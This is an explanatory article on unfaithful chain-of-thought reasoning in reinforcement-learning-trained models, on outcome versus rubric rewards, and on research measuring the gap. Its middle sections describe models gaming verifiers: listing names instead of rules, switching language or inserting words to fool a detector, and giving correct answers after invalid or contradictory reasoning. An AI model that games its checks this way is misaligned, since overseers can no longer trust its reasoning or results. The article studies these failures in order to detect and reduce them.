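# Unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning and rubric-based supervision in reinforcement learning

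## How reasoning models are trained, and what a rubric is

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers usually train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depends only on the final answer, the model can learn to give right answers after writing steps that are wrong, contradict the answer, or played no part in producing it. One remedy is rubric-based supervision, in which a language model also grades the written steps against a rubric, a list of criteria for that problem.

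Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, give an example from geometry. A drawing shows a telescopic door as a row of identical rhombuses. Each rhombus has sides 0.4 units long and an interior angle of 60°, and the door is 8.0 units wide when fully open. The task is to find the number of rhombuses, n. A rhombus with a 60° angle consists of two equilateral triangles, so its short diagonal is as long as its side. Each rhombus therefore adds 0.4 to the width, and n is 8.0 ÷ 0.4 = 20.

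The paper reproduces two model-written solutions. One takes the route above. It loosely calls the rhombus an equilateral triangle, but the width it derives from this is correct, as is the rest of the solution. The other also begins by dividing 8.0 by 0.4, but treats the resulting 20 as a count of rhombus sides. It halves this to 10 because "each rhombus has two sides", then adds 1 for the starting point to get 11. It then states that "upon revising the structure" the number should be 20, but shows no revision. Both solutions end in 20, so a reward based only on the final answer gives both full credit.

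### The training cycle

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and this text is called its chain of thought. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one. In reinforcement learning, whatever chooses the next action is called the policy. Here the policy is the model being trained, and each action is one token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, including the reasoning and the final answer. Because sampling is random, the same policy can produce different rollouts for the same problem.

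Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the cycle to three steps: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. This kind of training may go through a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written examples goes through its data once or twice.

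In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, a reward model trained on people's preferences between responses scores each answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method, in which a checking program replaces the reward model. The program compares the final answer with the known one, or tests whether the response meets a stated constraint, and returns a fixed positive number for success and 0 for failure. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is called an outcome reward.

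The reward then has to become a change in the model's parameters. One widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Jia and colleagues also use. For each problem the policy writes a group of G rollouts, and a rollout's score counts only in comparison with the others in its group. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

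that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needed a second network to estimate what reward to expect. In GRPO the group average does that job.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts (the group size in the AutoRubric experiments) for the door problem, and three of them end in the correct answer, 20. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.29, and each wrong one about −0.77. The update makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

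Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If both solutions above are among the three correct rollouts, the tokens of "we need to divide by 2" receive +1.29, the same as the tokens of the valid division. The rest of the GRPO objective does not depend on whether a step is valid either. It averages over the tokens of each rollout, so a single token counts for more in a short rollout than in a long one. It also clips the size of each update and adds a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model, though Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

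Under this formula, a group provides no signal if all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. If every rollout ends in 20, for example, training doesn't favor the good door solution over the bad one, or make either more likely than it is under the current policy. Many developers therefore select training problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

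Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to represent. Lambert discusses the problem as over-optimization and separates it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training problems and badly on new ones, by the same measure. In over-optimization, the model improves on the measure, but the measure stops tracking the goal. His examples involve reward models, which can give high scores to long, confident responses that are no more helpful, or to rare tokens whose repetition happens to raise the score. It is much harder to get a wrong number past a program that checks it, but the reasoning behind a correct number can still be wrong. Jia and colleagues regard shortcuts and self-contradictory steps that reach the right output as hacking of the training objective. One bad rollout is weak evidence of such hacking, since any model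 makes mistakes. The concern is that training strengthens the habit each time it is rewarded.

### Judges, process reward models and rubrics

A process reward model is a network trained to score each reasoning step. A good one would give low scores to both the halving of 20 and the extra 1. Jia and colleagues argue that such models are often unreliable on problems from a different domain, or on steps written by a policy whose output was not in their training data.

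A judge is a language model that grades a response according to written instructions. It needs no special training, and the simplest instruction is to give one overall mark. This mark is hard to interpret. Two solutions to different problems may both get 0.7, one because of a small arithmetic error and the other because of a missing argument, and the judge may give either solution a different mark if it grades it again.

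A rubric replaces the overall mark with a list of criteria. Teachers have long used rubrics to grade essays and projects. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria with four properties:

- **Explicitness:** the criteria stand in natural language.
- **Structure:** the rubric fixes how the criteria relate to each other.
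- **Decomposability:** each criterion is a separate unit.
- **Verifiability:** a grader can check each criterion independently, and another grader can reproduce the result.

The survey also sorts rubrics by what they grade and how finely. A rubric can grade the final response (output-level) or the steps leading to it (process-level). Its criteria can be scored on a scale or, at the finest level, as yes or no. AutoRubric uses process-level rubrics with yes-or-no criteria, averaging 3.47 criteria per problem and about 23 words per criterion. A language model writes these criteria by comparing the policy's own correct solutions. In other systems, a language model writes them with help from a stronger model.

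For the door problem a rubric might look like this (an illustration, not an item from the AutoRubric data):

1. The solution uses the 60° angle to establish that each rhombus adds 0.4 to the width of the door.
2. The solution sets the full width equal to the number of rhombuses times the width of one, 8.0 = n × 0.4.
3. The solution obtains n = 20 by solving that equation.

The judge receives the problem, the solution and the rubric, and scores each criterion 1 or 0. The rubric reward is the fraction of criteria that the solution meets. The judge does not need the drawing, because the criteria already contain what a solver has to find in it. Grading therefore takes less compute, but an error in the rubric directly causes an error in the reward.

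The first solution meets all three criteria. The second fails criterion 1 because it never uses the angle, and criterion 3 because it merely asserts the final 20. Criterion 2 is debatable, since the solution divides 8.0 by 0.4 but treats the result as a number of sides. A strict judge would give the second solution 0 and a lenient one 1/3. Either way, the two solutions now receive different rewards, so GRPO has a training signal even in a group where every final answer is right.

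### Three meanings of "faithful"

The full title of the AutoRubric paper includes the phrase "faithful multimodal reasoning", and many papers on the subject make similar claims of faithfulness. Across these papers, "faithful" can mean any of three properties, and a rollout can have one but lack another.

**The steps are valid.** *FACT-E* (2026), a method for evaluating chains of thought, uses "intra-chain faithfulness" to mean the logical dependence between steps and the correctness of their content. *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark for judges, defines a step as unfaithful in its prompt if the step does not follow logically from the ones before it. "Sound" is a clearer word than "faithful" for reasoning whose steps are valid and lead to the stated answer.

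Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, classify the soundness of reasoning by whether all the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. They call it confabulation when the conclusion follows but a premise is false, and non-entailment when the premises are true but do not support the conclusion.

**The reasoning agrees with the answer.** The main measure of faithfulness in AutoRubric is based on this property. A judge compares the conclusion that the reasoning implies with the final answer, without access to the correct answer. A mismatch is called reasoning-answer inconsistency. In one example, VL-Rethinker, an open model for text and images, measures a line against a ruler. Its reasoning puts the start of the line at 0 and the end between 5 and 6 centimetres, nearer to 5, and concludes that the line is about 5 centimetres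 long. Each step follows from the reported reading of the ruler, but the final answer is 4.

Conversely, if a rollout derives 11 for the door by the faulty route and then answers 11, its answer matches its reasoning, but its steps are invalid and its outcome reward is 0.

In the strict, causal sense, a model's stated reasoning is faithful if it is the reasoning that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output, though it may leave out minor computations. The paper also lists soundness as desirable but not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly and the text can report that accurately. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful chains of thought, also instructs its judge to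 assess faithfulness separately from the correctness of the steps.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of an explanation that has the first two properties but lacks the causal one. The company's researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku internally adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is valid and gives 95 but is not the method it had used. However, the model gave this explanation when asked afterwards, not as a chain of thought written before the answer.

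Cox and colleagues studied reasoning that models write before they answer. Using five small instruction-tuned models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, they trained a linear classifier to predict each model's eventual answer from its internal activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks the classifier's AUC was above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was lower on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.88, and this was also the task where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on easier questions the final answer was readable from a model's internals well before the text indicated it, while on harder ones the written reasoning was necessary.

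Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer. The answer often flipped, and the text changed to support it. In one case the model added the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The conclusion followed from this premise and matched the new answer, but the intervention had caused the change. The figures should not be extrapolated to models with long RLVR training, because the largest of these models has 9 billion parameters and the same intervention flipped few answers in a separate test on a reasoning model.

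The text of a chain of thought cannot show whether the answer depends on it. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, point out that a chain of thought may contain enough information to determine the answer even though the model took the answer directly from the prompt, for instance from a hint that the reasoning never mentions. To test for dependence, an experimenter has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. A judge with a rubric does not run this test. It can check that the steps are valid and, if a criterion or a separate instruction requires it, that they agree with the answer.

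Sometimes the text does give grounds for suspicion. Barez and colleagues describe a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12. It miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, later writes 13 without comment, and arrives at the correct perimeter of 30. The written steps would have given 33, so the model must have done some of the work without writing it down. The door solution that jumps from 11 to 20 is harder to interpret. Its final 20 may come from the division in its opening lines or from a computation the model did not write down, and a grader who has only the text cannot tell which.

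## Why rewarding only the final answer lets unsound reasoning through

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one problem. Two reach the correct answer by sound reasoning, two reach it by unsound reasoning, and four end in a wrong answer. Under a 0-or-1 outcome reward, the group mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are:

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|--|--|--|
| 2 with sound reasoning and a correct answer | 1 | +1 |
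| 2 with unsound reasoning and a correct answer | 1 | +1 |
| 4 with a wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

The update reinforces the unsound pair as strongly as the sound pair.

This alone does not show that training makes reasoning worse, because it leaves out the unsound rollouts that reached a wrong answer. If all four wrong rollouts were also unsound, the group would contain six unsound rollouts with an average advantage of −0.33, while the two sound rollouts would each have an advantage of +1. Training would then reinforce two unsound solutions but still shift probability towards sound reasoning overall.

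### The argument that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let α be the probability that a rollout with sound reasoning gets the reward, and β the same probability for unsound reasoning. If a fraction p of the rollouts is sound, the mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group the expected advantages are

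$$E[\hat{A}\mid\text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[\hat{A}\mid\text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The first is positive and the second is negative whenever α is greater than β. The paper assumes that α is greater because pretraining makes a model good at recognizing which conclusions follow from which arguments. Under that assumption, GRPO raises the share of sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

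The size of the effect depends on the difference between the success rates of sound and unsound reasoning. Suppose half the rollouts are sound and 90% of those earn the reward. (A sound rollout can miss it if, for example, the checker rejects the answer's format.) If 30% of unsound rollouts earn the reward, the expected advantages are about +0.61 for sound rollouts and −0.61 for unsound ones. If 80% do, the advantages shrink to about +0.14 and −0.14, and at equal success rates they are zero.

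Even a small difference might eventually be enough to eliminate unsound reasoning. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes about answers, and arrived at the same algebra. In their model, the difference between the checker's true-positive and false-positive rates decides the outcome. As long as it is positive, bad rollouts eventually disappear, and a noisier checker only delays this. If soundness is treated the same way, then under this model the 80% case should end where the 30% case does but start out more than four times as slowly, and a real training run may well stop before it gets there.

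A more serious difficulty is that "unsound reasoning" covers many different routes to an answer, and the theorem uses only their average success rate. If, in the 30% case, a quarter of the unsound rollouts use a shortcut that works 90% of the time and the rest succeed 10% of the time, the average is still 30%. But the shortcut has an expected advantage of +0.61, the same as sound reasoning, so training suppresses only the other unsound rollouts. In the model of Rad and colleagues, when several routes earn equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start, which could be the shortcut, eventually displaces the others. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from pretraining can happen to give right answers and that training may then reinforce it.

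Their experiments show that outcome rewards can encourage sound reasoning, but the improvement did not appear on every benchmark. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open text model, on mathematics with outcome rewards, and had a smaller reasoning model judge each chain of thought several times. Among correct answers, the average share whose reasoning passed this check rose from the first steps of training. They also compared the base model with a published model trained by the same recipe. On new competition problems from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model was more likely to produce at least one solution with both a correct answer and correct reasoning, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers.

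After 180 steps, however, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly in nearly every rollout, and a substantial fraction of these responses still contained flawed reasoning. Groups with only correct answers provide no training signal, so once the model reliably gets a problem right, the reward can no longer fix any remaining flaws in its reasoning on that problem.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found even less improvement in a smaller model. They counted correct answers with at least one logically invalid step, using the open model Qwen3-32B as the judge. Before training, these made up 20–40% of the correct rollouts of three models. While they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, its accuracy rose steadily but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed near 30%, so the number of flawed rollouts among them grew. The two studies used different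 models and judges, which may explain why the share of sound reasoning rose in one and stayed flat in the other.

### Guessing, elimination and remembered answers

Multiple-choice questions make it easier for unsound reasoning to succeed. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write its success rate as

$$\beta = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where n is the number of options and λ is the weight of blind guessing. The term s measures how strongly flawed reasoning still leads the model to prefer the correct option to the wrong ones. A blind guess succeeds 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten.

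Blind guessing does less damage than one might expect. In the example above, where half the rollouts are sound and 90% of those succeed, sound reasoning has an expected advantage of +0.66 if the other half guess blindly among four options, and +0.44 if they guess between two. Elimination can do more damage than guessing. If the wrong options are so implausible that flawed reasoning rejects them all 80% of the time, the advantage is back to +0.14, however many options there are.

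Guo and colleagues tested the effect of weak options on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They cut the training questions to two options, so the chance of a lucky guess was always 50%, and varied only the wrong option. They then tested the models on questions with ten options:

| Wrong option kept for training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|--|--|--|
| The one the model chose least often | 39.9% | 49.4% |
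| A random one | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| The one the model chose most often | 47.0% | 53.2% |

Replacing a random wrong option with the weakest one lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy by almost seven points, while using the strongest one raised it only slightly. The experiment did not grade the reasoning, so it supports only the claim that models learn less from questions that are easy to answer without solving them. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on a medical model, reports that a model can reach the correct option letter through completely illogical or factually incorrect steps.

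If the policy has memorized that the answer to the door problem is 20, it can write 20 after sound or unsound reasoning. Then α equals β, and sound steps have no expected advantage over unsound ones. The same is true when the model can work out the answer internally without using the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this from causal tests. Outcome-only training generally raised accuracy, but in 19 of 40 tasks the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning.

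### Answers that depart from the reasoning

Outcome-only training on problems with images can also make a model's reasoning less consistent with its final answer. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) followed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model for text and images, through about 140 training steps. It tested the model on 2,500 problems from five benchmarks, and a judge checked whether the reasoning in each response matched the answer. In one example, the reasoning derives X = −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct and earns the full reward.

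Over the run, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%. The share of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, and the share that were correct but inconsistent rose from 2% to 6%. The share that were both correct and consistent peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4%.

Before training, the model had an accuracy of 49.0%, and in 47.3% of its responses the answer was both correct and consistent with the reasoning. Outcome-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points but raised the share of correct and consistent responses by only 0.1 points. Other runs in the study used the same starting model and data but also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, and they showed no comparable rise in inconsistency. This suggests that the reward caused the rise, not simply longer training. A 3-billion-parameter version of the model was more inconsistent to begin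 with, and it also became more inconsistent under outcome-only training.

At step 140, only about a third of the inconsistent responses were correct, compared with nearly 60% of the consistent ones. This seems to conflict with the success-rate argument, since training should make less successful responses rarer. But these rates pool all the problems, whereas GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem. Inconsistent responses may be more common on hard problems, where a rollout whose reasoning reaches a wrong conclusion scores 0 if it gives that conclusion as its final answer and 1 if it gives the right answer instead.

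In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models are often rewarded for giving a final answer that contradicts their reasoning. They trained four Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on spatial perception, mathematics and visual puzzles, rewarding only the format and the correct answer. They collected about 719,000 responses to the training problems from early, middle and late in training, and used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning and final answer agreed. Mismatches persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were less frequent in perception tasks, where the model can often read the answer directly off the image, than in mathematics and puzzles. When the two disagreed, the final answer was correct more often than the answer implied by the reasoning.

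The study may exaggerate that result because it also counts a response as inconsistent if its reasoning reaches no identifiable conclusion, and such reasoning cannot imply a correct answer. For example, on the PuzzleVQA test set, the judge labeled 100% of the smallest model's responses inconsistent, yet 51% of its final answers were correct. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning.

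Their figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same puzzles are more informative, because most of its responses were consistent. About 78% of its inconsistent responses were correct, compared with 75% of the consistent ones. If the rates were similar on the training puzzles, an outcome reward did almost nothing to train the model to give answers consistent with its reasoning.

These results do not contradict the improvement Wen and colleagues observed. They studied a much larger model on text-only mathematics, where the result of a long calculation may be hard to guess. They also measured whether the steps were correct, while the two vision-language studies measured whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

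### What this could mean for new problems

An unsound method may give the right answer only because of some feature of the training problems. In the door problem, dividing the total width by the side of a rhombus gives the correct answer, 20, only because the angle is 60°. If the angle were about 77.4°, each rhombus would add 0.5 to the width and the correct answer would be 16. A policy that had learned to divide by the side without checking the angle would still answer 20.

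*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a failure of this kind in a controlled experiment. The tasks describe trains and ask for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, which is useless for any other train. A second checker renames the trains and cars before testing the rule, so a list of names fails but a real rule still works.

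The researchers trained two identical models, one with each checker. With the first checker, a gap opened midway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned after renaming, and the gap kept growing. With the second, it stayed near zero. This is direct evidence that training with an outcome check can teach a model a shortcut that fails on an equivalent problem. Here, however, the submitted answer is itself wrong, while in the door problem the answer is right and only the reasoning is wrong.

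Ding and colleagues provide the closest evidence on unsound steps behind correct answers. When they gave rollouts with such steps the same negative reward as wrong answers, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of new problems in the same subject. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model early on, when it can rarely produce a fully correct one, but hold it back later.

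In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran more detailed experiments on checkers that accept wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, added errors to a perfect checker, and tracked the models' true accuracy. Without added errors, true accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

Random errors mostly slowed training down, and systematic false negatives, where the checker consistently rejects a certain kind of correct answer, had the same effect. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

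Systematic false positives, where the checker consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only close to correct, the models learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50 almost every rollout earned the reward, and progress stopped. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also leveled off below its normal final value. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models had begun writing Python-like code, which they could not run, and inventing its output.

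To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a pattern's conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the pattern would receive from a perfect checker. If a pattern is common at the start and has a negative conditional advantage, rewarding it tends to cause collapse. If the value is positive, accuracy tends to level off instead. The overall error rate is a poor predictor of final accuracy. Accepting close answers on only one side of the true value produced fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse final accuracy.

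A correct answer with unsound reasoning resembles a systematic false positive because the same shortcut earns the same undeserved reward each time, so the model can learn it. The resemblance is closest if the goal is both a correct answer and sound reasoning. An outcome reward is then a checker with systematic errors, and the share of responses that meet both conditions may fall. Jia and colleagues recorded a rise and fall in correct, consistent responses, which looks like a mild case of this problem.

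The arithmetic experiments are a weaker comparison if we consider only accuracy. Their false positives were wrong answers, so accuracy fell as they spread. When unsound reasoning reaches the correct answer, accuracy suffers only on problems where the shortcut stops working. The researchers also inserted the false positives by hand, and a word such as "Certainly" earned the reward on every problem, whereas many reasoning errors lead to the right answer on only one problem.

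That last difference may matter a great deal. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. They kept the number of such answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded responses were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, because the checker penalized the answer on the other 63. When the same wrong answer worked on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, though runs varied widely, and it rose far higher under GRPO. By analogy, training should tend to remove two arithmetic slips that happen to cancel out, and to strengthen a habit such as eliminating implausible options, which is rewarded on many problems.

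The same idea could explain why some faulty checkers are harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models for 400 steps with either a programming benchmark's original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105. The original tests rewarded some wrong programs throughout training. Even so, on new tasks of the same kind, the main model trained with them scored only 0.2 percentage points below its counterpart trained with the stricter tests, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The rewarded errors were specific to individual tasks and did not become more common during training. Li and colleagues offer their explanation of such results as a hypothesis and have not tested it on full-size language models.

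## Recognising a correct answer that its reasoning does not support

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the reasoning faults behind correct answers into six types. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics with an outcome reward, then collected four responses to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a first list of faults. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training then checked the responses, and the researchers refined the list. One response can contain several faults. The examples below come from the paper.

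| Type | Example | Count |
|--|--|--|
| Generalizing from a few cases | The model sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every n. | 21 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | The model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. | 15 |
| Neglected precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x is not 0. The solution happens to be x = 2. | 34 |
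| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The triangle with the largest area, which the question asks about, happens to be equilateral. | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way. | 22 |
| Miracle step | The model solves an equation and gets x = −827, then writes the correct value, x = 73, in the next step. | 21 |

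The door solution contains a miracle step, the jump from 11 to 20. A false start that the model corrects, such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2", does not count as a fault.

### Three faults in one solution

One of the paper's examples asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that satisfy

$$g^{f(n)}(n) + f^{g(n)+1}(n) = 1 + f(n+1) - g(n+1)$$

for every n. The superscripts mean repeated application, so f²(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

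The model first tries f(n) = n with g(n) = n and rejects the pair because, at n = 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. It then tries f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, gets 4 and 2, and rejects that pair too. Under the heading "Try a different approach", it substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without explaining where the pair came from, which is the miracle step. A solution can legitimately begin with a guess, but it must then prove that the guessed pair works and that no other pair does.

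The model declares the new pair a solution after checking only n = 1, where both sides equal 2. That check does not prove the general case, though the proof would be easy to complete, because both sides equal n + 1 for any n.

Finally, the model tries to show that there are no other solutions. It substitutes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 again, but misreads f²(n) as n squared and gets n² + 1 = n + 1. It notes that this is not true for all n and concludes that its pair is the only solution. Mang and colleagues classify the misreading as an error that does not affect the answer, but the equation, taken literally, would mean that the model's own pair fails for every n above 1. Correcting the misreading would not help much, because the problem asks for all pairs and the argument examines only the one the model already has, so it does not prove that there are no others.

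### Serious faults and slips

A useful test is to repair or delete the faulty step and see whether the remaining steps still establish the answer. The paper illustrates the difference with two solutions to the same problem. In each round, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, and reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started.

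The first solution works backwards but counts each of the three movements as a whole round, so it undoes two rounds instead of six. It still gets the correct answer, (−7, −1), because two rounds, like six, return any point to its starting place. With five rounds instead of six, the same method would give a wrong answer. The second solution proves that two rounds cancel out, concludes that six do too, and then miscalculates one point while double-checking. This error is a slip, because the proof is complete without the double-check.

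By this test, miracle steps and numerical coincidences are usually serious, because no valid argument leads to the answer. Generalizing from a few cases and making unverified assumptions are serious when the missing proof is the main difficulty of the problem. Neglected preconditions, the largest group, vary more. One added line can fix some of them, but dividing x² = 2x by x loses the solution x = 0. Errors that do not affect the answer are mostly slips, but the paper also includes in this group pairs of mistakes that cancel each other out, and in those cases the written steps do not support the answer.

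In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models examine 1,920 solutions by the model Nemotron 3 Super to problems from the AIME 2026 competition and label defects as minor, major or fatal. The panel found at least one defect in 505 of the 1,536 solutions with correct answers, about a third. But solutions with correct answers averaged only 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 for those with wrong answers. Incomplete case analysis and unproven assumptions were less often fatal than continuing from a false premise. The researchers have not validated the severity labels, so these figures are only a rough guide.

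*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps models used as premises for later ones and found that most erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. Counting every error would therefore exaggerate how often a correct answer lacks support from its reasoning, especially in long chains of thought.

### When the answer and the reasoning disagree

In multiple-choice questions the final answer may also contradict the reasoning. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with outcome rewards on questions from Chinese judicial examinations, where more than one option can be correct. The share of inconsistent responses rose from 7% to 31%. The paper distinguishes three kinds of mismatch:

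- The reasoning excludes every option, but the answer selects one anyway.
- The reasoning accepts several options, but the answer gives only some of them.
- The reasoning settles on certain options, but the answer gives a different, unrelated one.

One question concerns a company that agrees to buy equipment it already has on loan. The seller keeps ownership until the buyer pays, and a fire destroys the equipment before then. The correct options are A (the buyer bears the risk) and C (the buyer still owes the price). After outcome-only training, the model's reasoning supports A and D and rejects B and C, the latter because the destroyed equipment has no value. Its final answer is nevertheless A and C, which earns full reward. This case is closest to the third kind of mismatch. A grader can catch such cases by listing the options the reasoning supports before looking at the answer.

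Reasoning gives no support to an unrelated answer or one it has excluded. Selecting too many options in the reasoning is less serious, because the reasoning supports the options in the final answer but doesn't explain why the others were dropped. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to write down why it excluded them. Most of the rise in inconsistency during training came from selecting too many options and from unrelated answers. By the end, 285 of 1,236 correct answers were inconsistent with their reasoning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced these labels, and its consistency judgments correlated only moderately (0.61) with a human annotator's.

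A miracle step can pass this check. If the reasoning jumps from −827 to 73 and ends there, a final answer of 73 matches the conclusion of the reasoning.

### Does the model remember the answer?

Mang and colleagues tested whether a model could answer without any reasoning, to find out how it can reach the right answer after a failed derivation. They made it output only a final answer and used beam search, which keeps the most probable outputs, to list its top 64 candidates. The list contained the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems answered correctly but with the other faults.

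This suggests that the model may have memorised some answers in pretraining and output them when its derivation fails. Random guessing cannot explain the result, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

Separate evidence also suggests that Qwen models had seen some of the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model recovered 39.2% of the problems in MATH-500, one of the benchmarks in the probe, from 40% of their text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs that Qwen3-4B had seen part of MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. Tests that show a model part of a problem can give false alarms. Counting only exact matches, *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) found false alarms when the test showed 80% of the text, but not when it showed 40% or 60%.

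Still, the probe does not prove recall. Finding the correct answer somewhere among 64 candidates is much weaker evidence than finding it as the model's first choice. For one problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which is as consistent with estimating the answer as with remembering it.

The problems with miracle steps may also have been easier, or their answers easier to guess. The researchers consider this unlikely to be the main explanation, because their model solves fewer than 20% of competition problems in one attempt. But the comparison covers only problems the model answered correctly, which are probably easier than average. The annotators also counted just 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83% and 63% may rest on few problems. The researchers call the link with memorization correlational.

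The model may instead work out the answer internally. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take people. The length of task that frontier models can complete without written reasoning has been doubling roughly once a year, although some test questions require only factual recall.

Changing the problem would give better evidence of whether a model computed its answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with small edits that alter a question's meaning. The model should adapt if it computes the answer, but will tend to repeat the original answer if it has memorised it.

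### How often leading models do this

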